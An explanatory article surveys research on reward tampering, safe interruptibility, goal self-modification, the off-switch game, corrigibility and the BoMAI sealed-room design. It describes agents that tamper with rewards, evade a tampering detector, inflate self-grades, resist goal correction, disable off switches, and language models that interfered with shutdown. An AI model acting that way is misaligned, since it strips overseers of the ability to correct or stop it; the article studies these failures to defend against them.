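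The robot's problem is that it learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. It could do better with decoupled feedback, which tells an agent about the rewards of states other than its current one. For example, it could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If up to three states are corrupt, reports on the shower from seven different states are enough, because at least four must be correct.

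Stories about good and bad behaviour could provide this kind of feedback, as could careful human evaluations back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable, because each action mainly reveals what that person thinks of the states they can soon reach. However, the theorem is about faulty sensors, and majority voting doesn't help if people make the same mistake everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't change where the corruption occurs, but an agent that carried a delusion box with it could corrupt every report.

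### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't check its rewards may do better by not maximising them. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilising agent, which picks at random from the options whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one, whereas a maximiser will pick a corrupt option if it looks best.

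Let n be the number of states and δ the threshold. The theorem assumes that at least (1 − δ)n states reach the threshold, and in the worst case q of those are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$$

A higher threshold improves the good options but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees a reward of (1 − √(q/n))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states qualify, and the guaranteed reward is about 0.94.

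Everitt and his co-authors tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01 to 0.03. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

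With only one goal tile, the agent averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds should admit the same two tiles, and choosing evenly between them would average 0.45, so the shortfall probably comes from the implementation. Even a perfect implementation would often end up on the corrupt tile, because good tiles are rare on this grid and the theorem requires them to be common.

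Quantilisation looks promising for the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent willing to accept a score 20% lower could choose among many winning strategies. The method is less promising for an agent that is good at finding new ways to tamper, because each one adds a corrupt option. The guarantee is also much weaker when the agent has to keep moving to earn reward, and Everitt and his co-authors describe their general version as unsuitable for practical use.

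### Paths from action to reward

The 2017 model takes the corruption as given. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study agents that cause it. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision.

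An agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. A diagram with no such path rules out an incentive to tamper, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another.

The main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two numbers on the grid determine the reward:

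$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The reward numbers start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them to +1 and −1. The agent can also change each number itself by standing on that number's tile.

With S₂ for the positions of the objects after the first action A₁, and Θ₂ for the reward function then in force, the diagram contains two important paths:

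$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

The agent can earn reward by moving objects (the left-hand path) or by changing what counts as success (the right-hand path). An ordinary reward-maximiser does both. It sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and then collects both, so one of each brings a reward of 2 per step instead of the 0 they would bring under the correct settings.

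### Judging the future by the current reward function

Schmidhuber, Legg's former co-advisor, proposed a way to remove the right-hand path while designing programs that could rewrite their own code. The agent uses its current reward function to score every possible future it considers. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Changing Θ tomorrow can't raise a score that the agent calculates with today's Θ. Like the monk who refuses narcotics, the agent avoids such a change because it would alter what the agent pursues.

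But the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, so it may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this later change in behavior into account from agents that don't.

An agent that takes account of later changes to its goals has a reason to prevent them, since a future self with different goals would work against its present ones. In the example, it collects rocks and avoids the user and the tiles that set the numbers. It doesn't tamper to get easier rewards, but it protects its mistaken goal from the people trying to fix it.

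An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if it would always pursue its current goal, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In the example, the user stands in its way, so it walks past, gets the correction and collects diamonds as intended. This depends on the layout of the grid, because the agent has no reason to seek out the user either. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or from other people. The choice between the two versions depends on whether the designers are more worried about accidental changes or about an agent that resists deliberate ones.

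Both versions need two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for instance, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The second is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. An agent that takes account of later changes needs a third assumption, that the reward function contains no useful information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change the function to see how the user reacted.

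### Learning from people without steering them

Another drawback of ignoring later corrections is that the agent can't prepare for them. An agent that expects to find out what people want could plan for several possible answers, but it might also try to influence which answer it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can learn its reward function while pursuing it, without trying to influence what it learns.

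In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. A banker can expect a reward of 10 and a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever the agent does, from any point onwards, and riggable otherwise.

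An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, that the environment alone determines the reward function (or the probability of each one), so the agent's questions only reveal facts. The process is uninfluenceable if the child knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the result.

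This difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. The two possible reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, still have a 50% chance each, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

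A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either career, the child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father under either reward function: 9 instead of 10 for a banker, and 0 instead of 1 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can cause such a loss under some reassignment of the reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

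One proposed remedy is to define the agent's goal counterfactually. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. It can write its own reward function and put that in the envelope. If it instead has to maximise the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by changing the contents.

In a grid version of the career example, their counterfactual agent pursued whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, which they defined as the correct goal. They compared it with an ordinary learner when both parents were certain to say "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided both parents, remained formally undecided and took the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but its true score was −0.1, while the counterfactual agent scored 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker"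 and the father "doctor", the ordinary learner went to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, which reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

Everitt and his co-authors apply two uninfluenceable methods to the rocks and diamonds example. A direct learning agent tries to satisfy the user's real wishes and treats everything the user tells it as evidence of those wishes. If it trusts the user's correction, it visits the user as soon as possible. A counterfactual agent predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It concludes that this reward function would favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

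Neither agent has a reason to mislead the user if the user's feedback affects the world only through the agent, the rewards don't depend directly on the feedback, and the feedback is uninformative about how the world will develop. But both agents have a reason to get information sooner, which they could do by forcefully interrogating the user.

Direct learning also requires designers to specify in advance how people's words and actions relate to their wishes. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent can learn more about this relationship from experience, but it may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, a user who notices a new danger only because of something the agent did may be unable to change its goal. Armstrong and his co-authors concede that a process people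 can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

Everitt and his co-authors suggest combining the methods. The agent would use uninfluenceable learning but ignore the possibility of people later changing the learning process itself. It would then have no reason to stop them from replacing a process that went wrong.

### Fake diamonds

Even a perfect, unchangeable reward function can give the wrong reward if its input is false. In another version of the grid, the reward function sees only four tiles near the agent and counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, which move with it like pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary reward-maximiser covers the view with them and goes to the goal area.

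In principle, a reward function that took all the agent's past actions as input could withhold reward for tampering. It could give a reward only if the agent had followed one approved sequence of actions, but designers who knew that sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* makes a more useful proposal, to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it sees. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera knows that they aren't real diamonds. It still needs to keep track of the real ones to predict what it will see if it takes the pictures off. If its reward depends on its beliefs about the real diamonds, taping up pictures doesn't increase that reward.

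This requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, and observations that at least sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. In a large neural network, interpreting the beliefs may be the hardest part. Further training might also change how the agent represents them. If (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal, and later training swaps the two positions, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that took such changes into account would have a reason to prevent updates to its predictions, while one that ignored them would not.

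### Experiments with rewards made of blocks

DeepMind researchers tested some of these ideas on neural networks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the reward signal, and the agent can push the blocks. Moving one block changes the reward for a single step, while moving the other changes it permanently.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this world to test a method that adapts decoupled feedback to ordinary training. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. It learns only from the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

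Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and carrying out tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent then receives. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, it receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. The extra 10 is equally likely to be added to either answer, so working still averages 1 more than tampering.

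The general proof uses the same idea. Let k be the action the agent asks about in state s, δ(s, k) the true approval, c the corruption and π the agent's policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the change to the network that makes k more likely. These changes average to zero, and c doesn't depend on k, so the corruption doesn't affect the expected update.

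The agents in the experiment had to collect apples, some of which were behind a locked door. The table lists the figures for the policy-gradient version of the method, which follows the equation, and for several other agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
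| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that could not alter its training rewards, and that agent presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident. But agents that maximised immediate approval, and so had no reason to create opportunities to tamper later, achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training without decoupling. Those agents also had an unusually good supervisor, a network already trained on the true rewards.

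The detector had reliably caught tampering in an agent it wasn't helping to train. But when the researchers used it in training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues consider their main assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails if an action can raise its own approval, for example by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good. People would also have to judge the long-term consequences of actions the agent hasn't taken. They might have to do this very often, since the researchers trained most agents for roughly 100 million steps, although many runs stopped improving much sooner.

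### Language models

A 2025 paper, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, applies the basic idea of decoupling to language models that grade their own work. It compares training in which the models' grades determine their reward with training in which they don't, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them substantially, especially when summarising, without becoming more accurate. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but significant overconfidence could remain.

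This supports the principle that a system shouldn't control the measurement that rewards it, but it is an easy case because the researchers could stop using the self-grades. When another model or a person grades an answer, the grader has to read it, and a persuasive answer can raise its own grade. Asking for a grade on an answer the model hasn't sent to anyone wouldn't solve this, because the grader would still have to read that answer, and the proof for decoupled approval fails in that situation.

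The researchers who ran the experiment also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company deploys it. A causal influence diagram of the training process would miss this incentive if it included only the official reward. Everitt and his colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to what the training objective encourages. If Turner is right that trained systems often don't pursue their reward, a system trained on an objective that doesn't encourage tampering could still have its own incentive to tamper.

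## Will a reward-maximising agent accept being stopped or corrected?

Any of these designs could still go wrong, so people need to be able to stop an agent and change it. But an agent that learns from experience also learns from being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the unrewarded walk outside, an outdoor job is worth 1 without interruptions but only 0.5 on average with them, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. The interruptions changed the task the robot was learning, although the reward was correct. Deleting the interrupted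 episodes from its experience is likely to bias the robot too.

This robot only avoids the rain. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

Orseau and Armstrong propose interrupting the agent through its own program. When the operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as standing still, as if it had chosen those actions itself. They call an agent safely interruptible if its behaviour, despite such interruptions, approaches what would be best with no further interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

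Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, each moves its old estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

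Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a_next is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose that outdoors, carrying a box is worth 1, standing still is worth 0, and operators make the robot stand still half the time. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning values the step outside at about 1, because it uses only the value of the best action available there. Sarsa averages the 1s and 0s, so it values the step at about 0.5 and learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa with a small change to its target, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operators imposed.

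They also wanted a result for ideal agents. AIXI is a poor candidate because it may never learn the best behaviour without extra exploration. They therefore adapted an agent that Hutter had defined with Tor Lattimore. This agent has a fixed list of environments, and it follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience. Occasionally, it acts at random for a while. In any deterministic computable environment, its average shortfall compared with the best uninterrupted behaviour tends to zero.

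This result is asymptotic, and it requires the button to fail sometimes so that the agent keeps exploring. In the theorem, the button works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so it still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps and becomes 99% reliable only after more than 10⁴³. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the reliability could rise faster. The theorem also compares the agent only with the best behaviour available from its current situation, so an agent that had wrecked the warehouse could still meet the standard by acting as well as possible afterwards.

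A more serious gap appears when an agent foresees the interruption. In another of their examples, an agent can stay in one state and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, or receive 1 per step by entering a second state, where operators may make it take an action that gives no reward. With γ at 0.5, the first plan has a total discounted reward of 1.8, and the second has 2 without interruptions. If the operators step in at least half the time, the second plan's total is at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive never enters the second state. To be safely interruptible, an agent must plan as if it will not be interrupted, even when it has good reason to expect that it will be.

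The theorem also covers only interruptions that replace the agent's actions. Cutting the power or locking the robot in a cupboard changes the world instead, and a good planner predicts such changes. If it can gain reward by preventing them, the theorem gives no reason to think it won't. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, says newspapers misdescribed the original work as a "big red button". Training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid such a button is much harder than installing one.

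Orseau and Armstrong also point out that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying at 1:59, but it won't if it plans as though the interruption will never come. Yudkowsky therefore treats interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility, an agent's wider disposition to let people correct it (*Interruptibility*).

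### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Correcting an agent often means changing its goal, so it matters how the agent values such a change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can change their own goals. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next utility function, the rule that scores how well things are going.

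Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and who it thinks will choose its later actions.

Suppose honest play earns 0.5 per step and γ is 0.9, so continuing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose also that an agent with the new utility function would stop trying to win and earn nothing more under the old one. Everitt and colleagues' three agents would then value the two options as follows.

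| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its current policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | 5 | 0.5 |

At time t, the hedonistic agent sums γ^(k−t) × u_{k+1} over future steps k, where u_{k+1} is the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their current utility function, u_t, instead.

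The hedonistic agent makes the change and may afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy it. The ignorant agent doesn't notice that the change will affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and could ruin itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues say that designers who treat the agent and its environment as separate, as AIXI's definition does, typically end up with an ignorant agent.

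Only the realistic agent both plans well and keeps its goal. It predicts that changing its utility function would make its later self play worse chess, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every change it actually makes to itself leaves its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, but the newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

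The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report a win, which would be reward tampering outside the agent itself.

Like the agent that collected rocks and avoided the user, the realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Everitt and colleagues accept that it will resist designers trying to replace a badly specified utility function. It might also switch off its own learning if learning would change its goal, or stop exploring because exploration reduces its utility. An agent can't be trusted to resist every bad change to its goal and accept every good one unless its design lets it distinguish them.

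### Death as missing probability

Being switched off for good is a more extreme change than getting a new goal. AIXI has no explicit idea of death, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find one hidden in its mathematics. Some of the programs in the universal prior stop producing output, and no general method can identify and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts (a percept is an observation with its reward) can therefore add up to less than 1. For a world-model ν, a history h and an action a, the missing amount is

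$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where e ranges over the possible percepts. If a world-model gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others 0, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 10% chance of death, because an agent that gets no further percept can take no further action. (A pause from which people later restart the agent wouldn't count.) Wyeth and Hutter wrote in 2025 that they knew of no strong arguments for this interpretation.

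The missing probability affects what the agent does because it adds nothing to the expected reward. The agent therefore acts as if death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Whether it seeks or avoids death then depends on whether it expects rewards above or below 0 while alive.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten cycles left. One action keeps it alive with a reward of 0.5 per cycle, and the other kills it immediately. With rewards between 0 and 1, living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

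In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which option the agent prefers, because every option loses the same amount. If that were true here, dying would be worth −10 and the agent would prefer the option worth −5. But death's value stays at 0 when the rewards change, because nobody specified a reward for it. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, and seeks certain death if all rewards are negative.

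AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step. After it has survived 20 steps, the risky world's weight has fallen to about 11%, because the chance of surviving that long there was only 12%. This happens even if the risky world is the real one. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk on the path it is following tends to zero. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it has no experience of surviving a jump.

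Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. Such rewards would make an agent want to die, so it would destroy itself as soon as it could, before improving itself to a dangerous level. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard. The agent might also find that the quickest way to get people to switch it off is to do something terrible, so wanting to be stopped would not make it any easier to control.

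### Asking a person who makes mistakes

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it can learn from their decision to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose only aim is to benefit a person. The robot has a plan that will bring the person some utility, positive or negative, but only the person knows its value. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or let the person decide whether to stop it. If the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options.

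People don't always decide correctly. The original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that people's mistakes followed a particular formula. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, a group that included Everitt and Hutter, removed these assumptions and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers:

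- p, the probability that the plan is good;
- G, the average gain if it is good;
- B, the average loss if it is bad;
- r₊ and r₋, the probabilities that the person decides correctly about a good plan and a bad one.

It follows from their analysis that the robot prefers asking to acting when

$$(1-p)\,r_-\,B \;>\; p\,(1-r_+)\,G$$

The left-hand side is the harm the robot expects the person to prevent, and the right-hand side is the benefit it expects the person to block by mistake. Suppose a good plan gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and the person judges plans correctly 95% of the time. A robot that is 90% sure its plan is good expects the person to prevent 0.95 of harm and block 0.45 of benefit, so it asks. A robot that is 99% sure expects the person to prevent 0.095 of harm and block 0.495 of benefit, so it goes ahead without asking.

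When the stakes are equal and the person is equally reliable about both kinds of plan, the inequality reduces to p < r, so the robot asks only if it trusts the person's judgement more than its own plan. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) rewrites the game using only these two probabilities.

This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But this robot ignores people when it is confidently wrong, which is when they most need an off switch. Its willingness to be stopped is only as reliable as its beliefs, and those may be what needs correcting. Making the robot extremely uncertain would keep it asking people, but it wouldn't be very useful if it asked about everything.

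### Two learning algorithms on a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and six colleagues, including Everitt, Orseau and Legg, turned several of these problems into small computer games. In each game an agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten tiles and collects reward. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures whether it behaves as the designers want.

In the off-switch game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route passes through a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable this mechanism by pressing a button, but reaching the button requires a detour. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12. The direct route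 therefore earns 42 if the agent doesn't freeze and −100 if it does, an average of −29. The button route always earns 38, so a reward-maximiser presses the button. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route earns 42 and the button route 38.

The proof for Q-learning doesn't apply here, because freezing the agent in place is different from replacing its actions. Another game shows that Q-learning's indifference to interruptions also has a drawback. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink whisky for an extra 5, after which it moves at random 90% of the time. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold when drunk, so drinking appears to add 5 with no downside. Sarsa learns from how the agent actually behaves when drunk, so it avoids the whisky. The property that makes Q-learning safe to interrupt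 also stops it from taking damage to itself into account, much like Everitt's ignorant agent.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, on all the games for a million steps each. Rainbow learns the way Q-learning does, while A2C learns from its own behaviour, as Sarsa does. With some tuning, both became quite good at collecting the visible reward. Neither did well on the hidden score in the games where it differed from the reward, including the off-switch game, and both struggled to get the best possible result in the other games.

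Leike and colleagues expected the first of these failures, because neither agent had any way to guess a goal it was never shown. The results leave open whether a better design would succeed, but they show that earning high reward is no evidence of safe behaviour where reward and safety diverge. The games are so simple that an algorithm that fails them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated settings, though passing them would be only weak evidence of safety.

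### What it would mean to be in control

By 2023 researchers had several methods for making agents easier to stop but no formal definition of success. They usually started from an informal definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

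Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn much of this into mathematics for the case of a single request to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window when they do. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If the person asks for a shutdown, the agent certainly shuts down, along with any other agents it has created.
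- *Vigilance.* The agent ensures that the person will ask for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable, for example by arranging for something to break when it stops.

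Together these conditions guarantee that the agent does the person no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does so. In every other case continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping. Caution ensures that always stopping has an average value of at least 0. If half of a chatbot's users would gain 1 from continuing and half would lose 1, a chatbot that met the conditions, and whose users asked it to stop only when they should, would produce an average gain of 0.5 per user.

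An agent can produce the same average without giving anyone control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask, so that it still stops whenever stopping is best for them. They call this shutdown alignment. It works as long as the chatbot has understood its users correctly, but a user who just wanted the chatbot to obey couldn't make it do so. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient agent and vigilant people are necessary and sufficient for people to keep control when their wishes change, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

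None of the earlier methods meets the full definition without strong assumptions. Indifference methods, such as safe interruptibility, remove the agent's reason to influence the button, but some versions also leave it with no reason to keep the button working or to avoid creating agents that can't be stopped. In a more careful version, the agent prepares for a shutdown but still doesn't make sure people know enough to ask for one. The robot in the off-switch game may ignore a person it considers unreliable.

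Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions, so it meets the definition whenever the conditions can be met. But they object that two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to what is really good for the person. Designers who could specify what is good for the person could build an agent to pursue it directly, and would have much less need for an off switch. Approximations may help, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer reversible actions, but the proof requires vigilance to hold with certainty. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other programs.

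The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could talk people into giving it more computing power while it cured cancer, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person wouldn't want to stop it. Soares's version forbids even attempting to manipulate people, but it is harder to test because it depends on the agent's intentions. Obedience can be tested from behaviour alone. In tests in 2025 and 2026, many language models let people shut them down, but some interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being explicitly told to allow shutdown.

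## How does the boxed, myopic agent learn and act?

An agent that gains nothing from power over the outside world has much less reason to resist people who want to stop it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed such an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It learns from rewards, as AIXI does, but it runs on a computer in a sealed room and maximises only the reward of its current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps.

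### The sealed room

The operator, a person who sets tasks and gives rewards, sits in the room in front of a screen. An episode goes as follows:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a text of limited length on the screen. It has no other kind of action.
3. The operator enters a text in reply, along with a reward between 0 and 1.
4. They repeat this for m steps, and then the operator may leave.

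The operator can also press a button to leave early. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by recording an empty text and a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If the operator leaves after 12 of 20 steps, BoMAI's total reward for the episode can't exceed 12.

A human operator gives BoMAI its rewards to widen the range of tasks it can do, not to act as a guard. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a promising research plan. A second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode.

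The argument for BoMAI's safety depends on a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues sketch one that they think a country or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and blocking one particular beam opens the door. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less risky than coal mining.

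The hardest part is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because it can carry vibrations. The paper proposes damping the vibrations and masking the rest with random noise, but leaves the engineering unsolved. It claims only that such a room could keep the information that escapes during an episode below a chosen number of bits.

The door rule also affects BoMAI's answers. In a comment on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes and BoMAI gives it at step 3 of 20, the operator leaves and BoMAI loses up to 17 points of reward, so it would answer no. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can do only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room.

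### Why outside power is useless to it

BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode. So nothing BoMAI causes outside can raise the total reward it is trying to maximise. In a causal influence diagram of the kind Everitt and his co-authors use, any path from an episode's actions through the outside world leads only to the rewards of later episodes.

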